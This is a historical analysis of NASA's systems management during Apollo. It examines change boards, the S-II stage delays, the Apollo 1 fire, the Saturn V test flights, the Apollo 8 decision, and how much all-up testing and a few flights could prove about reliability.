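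The most familiar change from this period is the command module's new hatch. The old one opened inwards, so cabin pressure pushed it shut. This made it light and easy to seal, but it helped to trap the crew when a fire raised the pressure. The proposal was to make the hatch open outwards.

Cabin pressure would now push the hatch open throughout the flight, so engineers had to make it much sturdier and give it complicated latches that sealed against tiny leaks but still released very quickly. The sturdier hatch and other changes after the fire made the command module heavier, so engineers redesigned the parachutes that lowered it into the sea. This gave them an extra 1,000 pounds to work with, which made other changes cheaper and quicker. Once the new hatch had been built, the astronaut Walter Schirra inspected it to make sure that a crew could get out. He commanded the first crewed Apollo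 flight in October 1968, 21 months after the fire.

Some other fixes caused new problems. Engineers replaced the nylon outer layer of the spacesuits with glass cloth, which does not burn, but the cloth wore away and shed particles that contaminated the cabin and made the astronauts itch, so they had to find a coating for it. They also invented a fireproof insulating coating, discovered that it absorbed moisture and conducted electricity, and had to invent another. A board could ask about side effects, but engineers could find some of them only by testing.

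Between June 1967 and July 1969 Low's board met 90 times and considered 1,697 changes, about 19 a meeting. It approved 1,341 of them, or 79%. NASA's collection *What Made Apollo a Success?* attributes the small number of rejections, 356, to earlier reviews by engineers. Separate panels also handled minor hardware changes early in development. The count of rejections therefore leaves out ideas that people dropped or never submitted because they knew the board would ask hard questions. It also doesn't show how much time the board saved, since nobody knows what the rejected changes would have done.

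There were disputes about who had final authority. *Race with the Decade*, a chapter of *Chariots for Apollo*, describes one over a cable. Managers from NASA and North American had agreed that one bundle would be wrapped, but Aleck Bond questioned the decision on behalf of a Houston board that reviewed materials. Low replied that the most senior Apollo managers on both sides had made the decision, and that Bond's board could only recommend. But the complaint led Low to require that all deviations go through his own board and then to Phillips for final review.

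### How paperwork saves time and wastes it

The European rocket Europa shows what can happen without firm control of interfaces, the places where parts meet. Different countries built its three stages. Johnson reports that when the Germans and Italians first brought their sections together, the connecting rings had different diameters. On one flight, the electrical systems of the British and French stages interfered with each other during separation, and the flight failed. Every flight that involved more than one stage failed, all but one because of interface problems.

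The Apollo centres set the details of each interface in agreed documents, which neither side could change alone. *Moonport* gives the example of the command module, which was Houston's responsibility, and the service tower that had to reach it on the pad, which was the launch centre's. Engineers can fix a mismatch found on paper by redrawing the plan, but if it is found only on the pad, workers may have to rebuild a finished part while everyone else waits.

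Suppose reviewing a change takes one week, and an uncaught mismatch causes a 13-week delay at the pad. Reviews then save time on average if they prevent such a mismatch in more than one change out of 13. The real case for reviewing is often stronger, because delaying one part by a week does no harm if that part has slack in its schedule, whereas a mismatch during final assembly is likely to hold up the launch. But if proposals arrive faster than the board can deal with them, the queue grows, and a review can take a month instead of a week.

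Something similar happened at the launch centre, which by 1968 had a worrying backlog of unapproved interface documents. A Boeing investigation that May found that irrelevant material in the documents made it harder for the centres to agree on them, and that the complicated processing wasted time. The launch centre overhauled its procedures and cleared the backlog before the first crewed flight in October.

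Rudolph's staff at Huntsville received so many instructions from so many offices that they spent several weeks working out which ones took precedence and putting the answer on a chart. Von Braun said, "We can lick gravity, but sometimes the paperwork is overwhelming." His deputy, Rees, thought configuration control was very fruitful given the size of Apollo's budget and the consequences of failure, but warned that the same level of control could be prohibitively expensive for a project with less money.

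Companies could also use the changes as an excuse for late delivery. *Delays in Apollo CSM and LM delivery dates* summarises Low's reply to the common claim that spacecraft were late because NASA kept ordering new work. Low, who was defending his own board, called the excuse "not valid" because the board had approved only essential changes, and for some early spacecraft it had agreed about six months earlier to accept only those needed for flight safety. North American's similar complaint in 1963, before these controls existed, was fair.

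The Air Force's experience suggests that paperwork for approving decisions should be treated differently from paperwork for recording them. Schriever saved months by removing officials who could delay a decision without adding much to it, but then lost months because nobody had written down what the engineers had decided. A change board both approves changes and records them, so its benefits can be hard to separate from the delay it causes. Sending only the changes with wide effects to senior boards was a sensible way to limit that delay.

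### Who objected

The new system lowered the standing of von Braun's laboratories. Their chiefs had worked together since the 1930s and 1940s and settled most technical questions with him by consensus. The 1963 reorganisation gave the program offices control of the contractors and left the laboratories in a supporting role. A colleague recalled that von Braun found the change "painful". In the memo explaining it to his staff, von Braun wrote that such a paper had been "needless" in the past.

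The laboratories did not readily accept the new arrangement. In 1964 von Braun and Rees assured headquarters that the project manager was "definitely in the driver's seat". A senior member of the Saturn V office wrote in the margin of the minutes that it would be good if this were so, and that top management should state it as policy and enforce it. Von Braun issued a detailed directive to that effect several months later. An insider recalled that in the meantime some managers harassed the laboratories by calling their chiefs to complain, claiming to act for Rudolph, or exposing the laboratories' failings. Yet the program offices depended on the laboratories' knowledge. Lee James, who managed the smaller Saturns, thought the laboratories gave Huntsville a depth that was rare in government.

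Rudolph's staff disliked writing the plans he demanded, which set out what each office would do and how, but most later changed their minds. They seldom looked at the plans again, but writing them had forced people to think about how their work affected other offices. The launch centre had a more practical difficulty, because the programme was already under way when the new rules arrived. Its managers did not announce plans to adopt Phillips's manual until September 1965, 16 months after he issued it.

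The contractors had expected NASA to leave them alone after they signed, but NASA stationed managers in their plants with authority to make some decisions on the spot, and sometimes told a company how to organise itself. James found that Douglas Aircraft, which built the third stage, had split responsibility for its Sacramento test site between its engineering and manufacturing divisions, so nobody could coordinate the work. "We forced Douglas to reorganize Sacramento into a separate entity," he told a NASA review in 1964. Rees later said that the contractors' resentment faded early in the programme as they saw the benefits, but he was on the side giving the orders, and companies that depended on NASA's contracts had good reason not to contradict him.

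## Did systems management keep Apollo on schedule?

Apollo fell behind schedule under Mueller. The first Saturn V flew ten months after the date he had set in 1963, the first lunar module was about as late, and no astronaut flew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968. Stephen Johnson, whose history covers both the Air Force missiles and Apollo, makes the fullest case that the programme would have slipped further without systems management.

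### Johnson's case

Johnson defines systems management as a set of structures and processes for rapidly producing "a novel but dependable technological artifact within a predictable budget". The definition combines what four groups wanted. Officers wanted speed, scientists novelty, engineers a dependable product and managers predictable costs. The budget could be large as long as it was predictable. Johnson writes that Congress in the 1960s would accept high costs for space but not surprises or spectacular failures, and that the Air Force's missiles had been failing more than half the time in the late 1950s. Inspections, reviews and change boards added to the cost of each vehicle, but by less than the cost of a failed flight.

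Johnson (2013) cites failure rates as part of his evidence. In *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture*, he says that after engineers adopted systems engineering and related methods, the rates fell from about 50% to between 5% and 10% for robotic spacecraft, and lower still for human flight.

Fewer failures should also save time. If a programme has to fly again after every failure, it needs on average 1/(1 − p) flights for each success, where p is the chance of failure. With four months between flights, a success takes eight months on average when half the flights fail, and about four and a half when one in ten fails. A programme that needed five successful flights would finish about 18 months sooner at the lower failure rate.

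It is hard to credit systems management with a saving like that on the Saturn rockets, though. Johnson himself says that von Braun's team achieved very high reliability without systems engineering, because it had already learned its trade through three decades of tests and failures. Huntsville did use some systems management, namely Mueller's program offices and change boards, but the Saturn I was already flying successfully before Mueller arrived. Engineers were also adding backup parts and testing hardware in simulated space conditions, and Johnson's figures don't separate these effects from the effect of better management.

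He also compares Apollo with Europa, the European rocket whose sections didn't fit together. On 3 July 1969, 17 days before the Moon landing, Europa failed for the fourth time in a row. The organisation responsible for it answered to seven governments and could neither award contracts nor direct the technical work. This is good evidence that a large project needs someone in charge. But the realistic alternative to Mueller's system was NASA as Holmes had left it, not an organisation like Europa's.

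NASA in the 1990s is a closer comparison. The agency cut back its reviews and paperwork under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and failures increased. It lost two Mars probes in 1999. However, it had also cut budgets and testing, and one of the cheap projects, Mars Pathfinder, landed successfully.

None of this measures delay. A review of Johnson's book in the journal *Enterprise & Society* accepts that schedules may have kept slipping, and says Johnson "asserts" that systems management minimised the rate of slippage. That word seems right, because proving the claim would require running Apollo a second time under the old management methods. It is still possible to check whether the system found the programme's worst problems early, whether managers then acted, and whether the landing was waiting for the part in trouble.

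### The second stage

North American won the contract for the S-II in September 1961. The stage was ten metres across, with almost a kilometre of welds, and some of the edges had to match to within a third of a millimetre. The company chose an aluminium alloy because it gains strength at the temperature of liquid hydrogen, but the alloy is difficult to weld. The company first insulated the hydrogen tank by gluing panels to the outside, but they kept coming off, and it eventually switched to spraying foam straight onto the metal.

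The S-II also had to make up for weight gained elsewhere. Von Braun remembered that the lunar module seemed heavier every time his staff talked to Houston. To carry one more kilogram to the Moon, engineers could remove one kilogram from the third stage, four or five from the second or 14 from the first. The third stage was already in production, and 14 kilograms was too much to cut from the first, so they made the second stage thinner.

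Von Braun's journal for 1963 already mentions cost overruns and poor organisation at North American. In June 1964 Huntsville discovered that nobody had fully qualified the insulation for the first flight stages, which also shocked the company's managers. That October a tank dome burst in a test before reaching its required pressure, because of a faulty repair weld.

In spring 1965 NASA responded by shortening the test programme. It cancelled the stage meant for vibration tests and moved those tests to the stage already assigned to structural strength tests. This reduced the factory's workload and saved $17 million. On 29 September, before the vibration tests, the shared stage broke apart under 144% of the design load. The structure had not been weak, but NASA had lost the hardware for both sets of tests. It moved the vibration tests to a third stage, the S-II-T.

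Eve Lichtgarn's review quotes Johnson's judgement that Apollo became "a tightly run development organization" in the two years after Mueller's appointment. Those two years ended in September 1965, but in October Edmund O'Connor, who managed Huntsville's contractors, told von Braun that "the S-II program is out of control."

Phillips took a team to North American from 22 November to 6 December 1965. NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) found that S-II manufacture was at least five months behind schedule and that several important items had slipped by more than a year. Each department set its own tasks, schedule and budget, and program managers directly controlled less than half of the labour on their programs. "Plans are changed to reflect performance," the team wrote. Nineteen months after Phillips had issued his manual, the engineering departments were not following the agreed rules for configuration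 management, which showed that NASA's system had not taken hold at the company that most needed it.

Mueller wrote to Lee Atwood, the company's president, on 19 December. In the letter, which NASA has published, he said he expected the first Saturn V to fly three to nine months late and blamed the delay "entirely" on the S-II. He reminded Atwood that they had discussed the danger signs a year and a quarter earlier, and regretted not having been more insistent then. So NASA's top managers had known about the trouble since about September 1964, but they lacked a way to make the company change, or the will to force it.

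Managers did act after the review. In January 1966 Robert Greer, a retired Air Force general, took over the S-II at North American. He held a 45-minute meeting every morning where planners and assembly-line engineers criticised one another's work. Rudolph spent heavily on overtime and extra staff. Rees had warned von Braun in a private memo that an explosion might destroy the S-II-T.

The S-II-T burst on 28 May 1966, while technicians were checking its hydrogen tank for leaks. Sensors and relief switches had been disconnected during earlier tests, and the crew raising the pressure didn't know. Five men were injured. Johnson estimates, from experience rather than a count, that human error or miscommunication causes 80% to 95% of failures. Formal checks are supposed to catch such mistakes. Investigators also found tiny cracks in the tank, and inspectors then found more in other stages.

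The first flight stage left the factory on 31 July, did not have its test firing until December, and reached the Cape in late January 1967, the month Mueller had planned to launch it. After more trouble with welds that summer, the rocket flew on 9 November.

Better management could have prevented some of the ten-month delay, but probably not all of it, because even a well-run company would have had to learn how to weld the tank's most difficult joint. Late in 1966, a team from NASA and North American reduced the humidity in the welding area from more than 50% to 30%. It also had the tank turn past a fixed welding tool instead of moving the tool around the tank. But North American didn't make its first faultless weld at that joint until January 1968, two months after the first Saturn V flight.

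Development of the first stage went more smoothly. Von Braun's older, hands-on methods may have helped, since Huntsville's engineers designed the stage with Boeing's and built the first two flight stages themselves. But its kerosene fuel was also much easier to handle than liquid hydrogen. Huntsville's involvement did not always help, either. Greer thought that its engineers and paperwork sometimes got in the way of catching up.

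### Paying for the wrong stages

The S-II was the pacing item for the first Saturn V. A survey in autumn 1965 forecast that the first three S-II flight stages would reach the Cape 19, 17 and 6 weeks late, and Phillips said the stage would determine when the rocket could fly. The rocket's other two stages were in good shape.

At about the same time, NASA was negotiating bonuses for delivering those other two stages early. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, later examined the contracts. Huntsville had proposed rewarding punctual delivery, but Mueller told it to reward delivery ahead of schedule. The contracts offered $26.2 million in schedule bonuses, and the two companies earned about $11.5 million of it. Every stage for which NASA paid an early-delivery bonus then went into storage, because the part holding up the rocket had not yet been delivered.

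NASA replied that the extra time was a hedge against unforeseen problems and that the S-II's position was improving. A hedge can be sensible, but GAO found little evidence that the S-II's position was improving. GAO also noted that earlier in 1965 NASA had deliberately delayed many of the same deliveries. Huntsville estimated the cost of those delays at $22 million, and the contractors estimated it at $33 million. Mueller's office had enough information to identify the critical path but still spent money on work outside it.

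### The fire

The three astronauts who died on the launch pad on 27 January 1967 were rehearsing for the first crewed Apollo flight, which was due the following month. In late 1965 NASA had scheduled that flight for October 1966, so the spacecraft was already about four months late.

A board under Floyd Thompson, director of NASA's Langley centre, investigated the fire but never established what had started it. The board did identify the conditions that made the fire deadly: pure oxygen under pressure in a sealed cabin, a lot of flammable material, vulnerable wiring and no quick way out. The people responsible for the test had not classed it as hazardous. According to Lichtgarn's review of Johnson's book, the investigators found no flaw in the basic organisation of Apollo's management.

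That last finding deserves some caution because President Lyndon Johnson had let NASA investigate itself. Harold Finger, a senior NASA manager at the time, praises the investigation as quick and thorough in his foreword to NASA's *Project Apollo*, but a NASA board was less likely than an outside one to condemn NASA's organisation. The gaps in the spacecraft's configuration records also cast doubt on such a favourable finding.

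On one reading, schedule pressure and weak control caused the Apollo 1 fire. *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that Mueller constantly told his centres to finish today's work "and some of tomorrow's work also", though he did not mean them to sacrifice quality. Thirteen months before the fire, Phillips's team had found poor workmanship at North American. NASA's inspectors were catching many defects that the company's own inspectors had missed, and hardware was leaving the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do.

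This evidence explains the bad wiring better than the use of pure oxygen. NASA had already used pure oxygen in Mercury and Gemini, partly to save weight, so haste on Apollo did not start the practice, though it may have discouraged people from reconsidering it. Mueller admitted that nobody had appreciated how dangerous a spark could be in pure oxygen.

The handling of Phillips's findings is more damaging to the case for the system. Webb apparently did not know about the report until after the fire. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968) records that senators learned of the problems with North American during their hearings on the accident. In the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project's *Interview Transcript* (1998), Mueller said he thought he had "buried that report deeply", because it listed faults without remedies and he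 did not want to defend it to Congress and the press. That description is unfair to Phillips, whose report contains many recommendations. Mueller had set up his program offices to report bad news quickly, and they reported it to him, but he kept it from going further.

In the same interview, Mueller says that dual reporting was working "very well indeed" by the time of the fire and that it made the programme's recovery possible. Given the missing records, this is too generous a description of January 1967, but the work that followed supports his point about recovery. Besides Low's change board, NASA set up specialised groups to look for hazards, and one of them solved the oxygen problem without a major redesign.

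*Race with the Decade* describes how NASA chose the atmosphere for the command module's cabin. Many people wanted a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen for the whole flight. That would have meant rebuilding the module to hold a higher pressure, and a fault in the control system could have filled the cabin with nitrogen and killed the crew without warning. Gilruth's Flammability Board, set up in September 1967, ran dozens of fire tests. Engineers found that flames spread less readily in pure oxygen at the low pressure used in orbit, so the main danger was on the ground. The board settled on 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen for the launch pad, with the proportion of oxygen rising as the cabin vented during the climb. Mueller's certification board accepted this on 7 March 1968.

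The reviews also caught a mistake before it reached the launch pad. Low wanted to launch the lunar module filled with pure oxygen, which seemed safe because no crew would be inside and nitrogen would surround it. Huntsville pointed out that escaping oxygen could meet hydrogen leaking from the third stage below, and Houston gave way. The two readings of the fire are therefore compatible. Apollo's managers dealt well with dangers they had recognised, but they failed to recognise the danger of the fire in time.

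### The lunar module

The first lunar module to fly, LM-1, was due at the Cape on 16 November 1966 but arrived on 27 June 1967, seven months late and three months after its original launch date. It flew without a crew on 22 January 1968. The computer shut down the descent engine after four seconds because the spacecraft was gaining speed too slowly, but controllers switched to a backup plan and met the main objectives. In March, Mueller's certification board decided that a second uncrewed flight was unnecessary, which removed one mission from the sequence.

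The lander was still too heavy, and it had other faults. The most worrying to NASA was in the ascent engine, which had to lift the astronauts off the Moon. Its combustion was unstable, and Bell, the engine's builder, was struggling to fix the injector. In 1967 NASA had hired Rocketdyne to develop another injector in parallel, much as Schriever had used competing suppliers for his missiles. In spring 1968 Low chose to combine Bell's engine with Rocketdyne's injector. By June the combination had passed 53 tests, and NASA expected to finish qualifying it by mid-August.

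NASA's early decision to hire Rocketdyne as an alternative to Bell is probably the best case of management saving time on the lunar module. Rocketdyne's contract ran for about a year, so if NASA had waited until spring 1968 to start it, the engine might not have been ready until spring 1969, leaving very little time before the July landing. Bell might have solved the problem itself by then, so the saving is uncertain, but NASA did not have to depend on Bell's success.

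NASA dealt less well with cracks in the lander's aluminium structure. Engineers had surveyed the risk in 1964, but Gilruth later told Mueller that they had not done the job properly. By mid-February 1968 Grumman had inspected more than 1,400 components on six landers, but could not reach some parts deep in the structure. It found no major cracks and used a more suitable alloy in parts not yet assembled.

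Control was also weak among the smaller suppliers. Early in 1968 Mueller's deputy, Edgar Cortright, visited nine of them and found that neither Grumman nor North American knew enough about its suppliers' work to predict deliveries accurately. NASA officials also found that Bell had been lax about configuration control. This weakness was serious because a late valve from a supplier could delay a lander as much as a mistake at Grumman could.

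### Three delays at once

The table compares planned and actual dates for the first flight of each main part of the lunar vehicle. For the command module, it uses Block II because Block I, the version that burned in the Apollo 1 fire, could not have gone to the Moon.

| First flight | Planned | Actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | January 1967 | November 1967 | 10 months |
| Lunar module | about March 1967 | January 1968 | 10 months |
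| Block II command module | July 1967, as of December 1965 | October 1968 | 15 months |

The three delays add up to 35 months, but they overlapped. If all the later work had taken as long as planned, the landing would have slipped by about 15 months, the length of the longest delay. If the S-II had been ready on time, NASA would have had a Saturn V in January 1967, but no spacecraft able to land anyone on the Moon. The long repairs after the fire also gave the rocket's builders time to catch up.

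The fire delayed the first crewed flight by 20 months, but it delayed the landing by less because the lunar module was also late. The lunar module first carried astronauts in March 1969, five months after the command module did, and NASA had to send Apollo 8 to the Moon without one. Changes made after the fire slowed the lander too, but LM-1 was already ten weeks overdue on the day of the fire, and the fire didn't cause the ascent engine's problems. Without the fire, NASA would still have had to wait for a lander, though the landing might have come some months earlier.

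## What happened when the Saturn V flew?

The late second stage reached the Cape in January 1967, but the first complete Saturn V, AS-501, did not fly until November. According to Bilstein, the agenda for a March briefing of Phillips mentioned 1,200 problems with the vehicle. Work teams planned to clear 80 a day, so clearing them all would have taken 15 days. One was a stray bolt in an F-1 engine. Engineers had to find out how it had got there as well as remove it.

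By June workers had stacked the stages. North American then found about 80 weld flaws in the sixth S-II flight stage, and the first S-II, already in the stack, had similar flaws. Workers had to take the rocket apart again. Boeing checked the rocket's first stage, which it had built, and cleared it after some alarm. Because the stages were built concurrently, inspectors got this warning before launch, but the same welding fault had also spread across several stages. Late in June headquarters ordered the programme to allow only changes essential for safety or mission success.

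The rocket left the assembly building on 26 August. Launch crews then rehearsed the countdown, which should have taken about a week. It took three weeks, and they had to repeat parts of it three times. Valves in the first stage opened together instead of in sequence. Crews filled the second stage's oxygen tanks too fast and damaged parts of the stage. Moisture short-circuited cables in the third stage, and the ground computer worked only intermittently. Rudolph said he was not surprised, since so many parts were working together for the first time. He also complained that many production parts fell short of the standard set in the qualification tests. This was a serious weakness because the programme relied so heavily on ground testing.

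In NASA's *Apollo 4 Pre-Launch Press Conference* (1967), held the day before the launch, von Braun gave another reason to expect delays. He said that thousands of sensors made NASA unlikely to launch a rocket with a faulty part, but also made it more likely that some reading would stop the countdown.

When a reporter asked at what point the flight would count as a success, Mueller said he would consider it successful "in any event", because NASA would learn from a failure. By that standard, no flight could have been evidence against all-up testing. Seamans thought the method had already proved worthwhile, because preparing for a complete flight had advanced the hardware and training faster than a step-by-step programme would have.

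### The flight of 9 November 1967

AS-501 flew as Apollo 4 and lifted off at 7:00:01 a.m. The first stage ran for two and a half minutes and the second for about six, shutting down 3.5 seconds later than planned. The third stage put the spacecraft into orbit, coasted for about three hours and then fired again, as it would have to when sending a crew to the Moon.

That restart was one of the hardest parts of the flight. In orbit the propellants are nearly weightless and can drift away from the pipes that feed the engine, so the stage had to accelerate gently to settle them. It also had to cool the engine again to the temperature of liquid hydrogen. The second firing sent the spacecraft more than 16,000 kilometres from Earth. The spacecraft then re-entered the atmosphere at about the speed of a return from the Moon, and the new heat shield survived.

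The launch complex also passed its first real test. Steel arms held the rocket down until computers confirmed that all five engines were running properly, and the strain stretched the launch platform by about 20 centimetres. Even a perfect first flight under Holmes's plan would have shown nothing about the upper stages or the spacecraft. Von Braun admitted to Rudolph afterwards that he had never thought a flawless three-stage flight was possible on the first try.

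NASA's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* found that all major systems stayed within their design limits and that no malfunction harmed the mission, but it recommended refinements to the propulsion of all three stages. A vibration that was mild on this flight became alarming on the next, so the flight's success did not mean that the rocket was free of faults.

### Three engines out

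According to *Man on Apollo*, NASA intended AS-502, which flew as Apollo 6, to be the Saturn V's final qualification flight. It lifted off on 4 April 1968 and went well for about two minutes. Then the whole rocket began to vibrate lengthwise about five times a second.

Engineers call this "pogo", after the pogo stick. The thrust of the F-1 engines naturally pulsed at about 5.5 cycles a second. The rocket's structure had its own frequency of lengthwise vibration, which changed during the flight and peaked at 5.25 cycles a second after about 125 seconds. The two frequencies were then so close that each pulse of thrust reinforced the vibration, as well-timed pushes make a swing go higher. The shaking lasted less than ten seconds and did not destroy anything, but it was worst at the top of the rocket, where astronauts would sit.

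The second stage had a different problem. In each J-2 engine, a thin line carried liquid hydrogen to the igniter. On engine 2 this line leaked and then broke, and hot gas from the combustion chamber escaped through the break. As the pressure fell, the engine's safety system sent a signal to close its fuel and oxygen valves. But the wires to the oxygen valves of engines 2 and 3 were crossed, so the signal closed the oxygen valve on engine 3, which had been working normally. Within about a second the stage had lost two of its five engines.

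The instrument unit steered the rocket on the remaining three engines and ran them longer than planned. The third stage also burned longer and reached a lopsided orbit. When controllers ordered it to restart two orbits later, it didn't, because its igniter line had also failed. They separated the spacecraft and used its own engine to set up another test of the heat shield.

The flight fully met nine of its sixteen primary objectives, partly met six, and failed one, the restart. Von Braun said that a crew would have returned safely, but he also said, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon."

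### Breaking the lines on the ground

Temperature readings from the tail of the second stage showed cold gas flowing near the top of engine 2 well before it failed, then a burst of hot gas just before it shut down. Engineers from Huntsville and Rocketdyne worked out from these readings that the igniter line had leaked and then broken. They still did not know why, since the lines had survived ground testing.

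They first repeated the ground tests with higher pressures, faster flows and stronger vibration, but the lines still held. They suspected the bellows, folded sections near each end that let the line expand and contract. Some rates of flow made the bellows buzz but didn't break them. Then Rocketdyne put eight lines in a vacuum chamber and pumped liquid hydrogen through them at the normal rate. All eight broke at the bellows within 100 seconds.

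The fault had not shown up in ground firings because liquid hydrogen is cold enough to turn air into a liquid. The liquid air collected between the bellows and the metal braid around them and damped the vibration. In space there was no air to liquefy. Engineers could have run any number of further ground firings of the same kind, adding to the engine's record, without finding the fault.

Engineers replaced the bellows in the igniter lines with bends in the pipe. To reduce pogo, they put helium gas into cavities in the first stage's oxygen lines as a shock absorber. They also planned to check the wiring of each oxygen valve separately on later rockets. In August 1968, four months after the flight, test firings in Mississippi showed that the new igniter lines and the pogo repair worked.

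All-up testing did help here. Because the upper stages were live and the rocket kept flying, one flight exposed both the pogo in the first stage and the weak igniter lines in the two upper stages, and engineers could fix all of these problems together.

### How the third Saturn V came to carry a crew

In September 1967, Gilruth strongly urged a third uncrewed flight of the Saturn V. At the press conference that November, Seamans insisted that this was the official plan. Phillips added that NASA could put a crew on the third rocket, AS-503, if the first two flights were very successful and NASA needed no more data.

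AS-502 did not meet that condition. Mueller nevertheless wanted a commitment to a crewed flight before he testified to Congress on 23 April 1968, less than three weeks after the launch. Von Braun asked for more time because his staff were still studying the data, and Mueller eventually agreed. On 24 April Phillips recommended preparing AS-503 for a crew, with the option of flying it uncrewed. NASA would now rely on ground tests of the repairs rather than on the two very successful flights Phillips had earlier spoken of.

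AS-503 was supposed to test the lunar module in Earth orbit, but the first module meant for a crew was late. It arrived at the Cape in June with more than 100 deficiencies, according to *Tastes of Triumph*, a chapter of *Chariots for Apollo*. On 9 August George Low proposed sending the command and service modules into lunar orbit without the lunar module. He told the centre directors that such a flight in December might be the only way to meet the deadline.

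At a meeting on 14 August, Thomas Paine, Webb's deputy, played devil's advocate. He pointed out that his colleagues had recently been unsure whether to put a crew on the third Saturn V at all, and now wanted to send that crew to the Moon. Von Braun replied that once NASA had decided to put people on the rocket, it did not matter how far they went. That was a fair answer about the launch, which was almost equally dangerous wherever the crew was going, but a spacecraft failure would be more dangerous at the Moon, because the crew would need about three days to get home, compared with hours from low Earth orbit.

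Mueller and Webb were in Vienna at the time. Mueller was unreceptive at first, and Webb was shocked. Webb soon let planning go ahead, provided that NASA announced only an Earth-orbital flight and made no final decision until a crew had tested the redesigned command module on Apollo 7.

Mueller required a formal review of the rocket before recommending a crew. On 19 September his certification board and staff went through every AS-502 problem, its repair and the tests of that repair, and the board cleared the Saturn V to carry people. Apollo 7 flew successfully in October.

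On 10 November Mueller asked Low and Phillips what had to work for the crew to come back from the Moon. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, they named the service module's main engine, which had to fire to leave lunar orbit, and at least 60 hours' supply of oxygen. Mueller also asked the contractors' executives what they thought. Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas, which built the third stage, preferred a loop around the Moon without entering orbit, because only one crew had flown the spacecraft. William Bergen of North American doubted that the spacecraft would perform as well as it had on Apollo 7, but thought that a repeat of that flight would be "a risk with no gain". Nearly all the others supported going into lunar orbit. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they were speaking in front of their customer and two of them had no working hardware on the flight.

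Phillips (1968), in *Apollo 8 Mission Selection*, set out the case for and against in a memorandum to Mueller the next day. He listed these objections:

- One crewed flight might not have exposed every weakness in the Block II design.
- The crew's lives would depend on the main engine firing to bring them home.
- Backup systems would have to last three days if something went wrong in lunar orbit.
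- NASA could test the new computer programs in a high Earth orbit. Only landmark sightings and lunar navigation required going to the Moon.

He answered mainly that nearly everything the crew needed to survive had a backup. The exceptions were two parts of the main engine, the injector and the thrust chamber, which were simple and strong. Mueller had records showing four failures in 3,200 firings of all versions of the engine, or one in 800, and none with a complete system of the current design. Without the weight of a lunar module, the spacecraft would come home with more than a quarter of its main propellant unused. The crew could also cut the mission short at several points, by staying in Earth orbit or by swinging round the Moon without entering lunar orbit.

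Leaving the lander behind also removed a possible refuge. In April 1970 an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the crew survived on their lunar module's supplies. Apollo 8 carried only a dummy lander, so its crew would probably have died in a similar accident. The accident shows how much Phillips's case depended on backups inside a single spacecraft. It doesn't show that Apollo 8 was about to fail in the same way, because Apollo 13's tank had a history of damage.

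Paine, by then acting administrator, approved the lunar flight on 11 November and confirmed it in writing a week later. Dieter Grau, who ran quality control at Huntsville, had been uneasy while the contractors were agreeing that the rocket was ready. Von Braun let him recheck the whole vehicle, and Grau's staff found many small mistakes. Grau later called the recheck "kind of a life saver". Apollo 8 lifted off on 21 December 1968 with Frank Borman, James Lovell and William Anders. The engines worked, and Bilstein reports no lengthwise vibration. The crew orbited the Moon and returned safely on 27 December.

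### How much can two flights prove?

Two flights are too few to tell us much about a rocket's reliability. The table, calculated for this report, gives the range of true success rates that fits each record. It leaves out any rate that would produce a record at least that good, or at least that bad, less than one time in twenty.

| Record | Lowest rate that fits | Highest rate that fits |
|---|---|---|
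| 1 success in 2 flights | 3% | 97% |
| 2 successes in 2 flights | 22% | 100% |
| 2 successes in 3 flights | 14% | 98% |
| 3 successes in 3 flights | 37% | 100% |
| 10 successes in 10 flights | 74% | 100% |
| 29 successes in 29 flights | 90% | 100% |

Lucas, in his foreword to Bilstein's history, counts no Saturn V launch as a failure, which makes the record before Apollo 8 two successes in two flights. Judged by what a flight to the Moon required, one in two is a fairer count, and almost any underlying success rate is consistent with it. If NASA had flown Gilruth's third uncrewed flight perfectly, the lowest plausible success rate would have risen only from 3% to 14%. Even the ten uncrewed flights that von Braun's team would once have wanted could not alone have shown that the rocket would work more than three times in four, even if all had succeeded. Any affordable test programme, stepwise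 or all-up, had to rely mostly on other evidence.

The table also counts every flight as a trial of the same rocket, but engineers had changed AS-503 to remove the faults they had found. The managers were therefore relying on the explanation of those faults. For the igniter lines they had strong evidence, because engineers had reproduced the failure in all eight vacuum-chamber tests, could explain why earlier tests had missed it, and had removed the part that broke.

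Ground tests added far more trials than the flights could. Ten F-1 engines flew on AS-501 and AS-502 and all of them worked, which by itself puts their reliability at 74% or better. The ground tests put it above 99%. But a figure from ground tests can mislead when the test stand differs from space in a way nobody has thought of, as happened with the igniter lines. Flights were still necessary to find such faults, and which flight revealed them was partly luck.

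We can make a rough estimate of that luck. Twelve J-2 engines flew on the first two Saturn Vs, and the igniter lines failed on two of them. If every engine had the same kind of line and a one-in-six chance of failure, the chance that all twelve lines would hold was about 11%. NASA might then have put a crew on the third rocket with the fault still in it. A third uncrewed flight would have cut the chance of missing the fault to about 4%, so Gilruth's caution had real value even though the extra flight would hardly have changed the success rates in the table.

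NASA was luckier still that no Saturn V exploded. Officials said at the press conference that a second launch pad would be available within about six months if the first was badly damaged. Michael Collins, who flew on the first landing mission, thought NASA would have needed several years to recover if a Saturn V had exploded on a test flight. The spare rockets would not have helped much, since they shared the same design.

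The sensors and vacuum tests would have been good engineering even if Apollo 8 had failed. The decision to send a crew to the Moon is harder to judge. NASA had good reasons to trust the repairs, but it had never tested them in flight, and it chose the mission partly because of the deadline. The crew's safe return is weak evidence that the risk was small, since a mission with a one-in-four chance of disaster would still usually succeed.

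## How much time did all-up testing save?

Most accounts of Apollo credit all-up testing with saving time, but few give a figure. The headnote to Mueller's order of October 1963 in a NASA document collection credits it with speeding up the programme "by at least several months", but shows no calculation. *Building Saturn*, a short history of the rocket, calls stepwise testing costly and slow but gives no figure. Mueller thought Huntsville's test programme would miss the deadline, but his account (Mueller 1998) doesn't give the number of months.

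Bilstein writes that four separate flights would have taken 12 extra months and puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. The 12 months is almost certainly the total for the three extra flights, since Holmes's four-month spacing gives exactly that figure, though Bilstein's wording could also mean 12 months per launch, or three years in all. His note cites a magazine article and a NASA press conference, both from around the time of the first launch, so the estimate probably came from people who had just risked the programme on the method.

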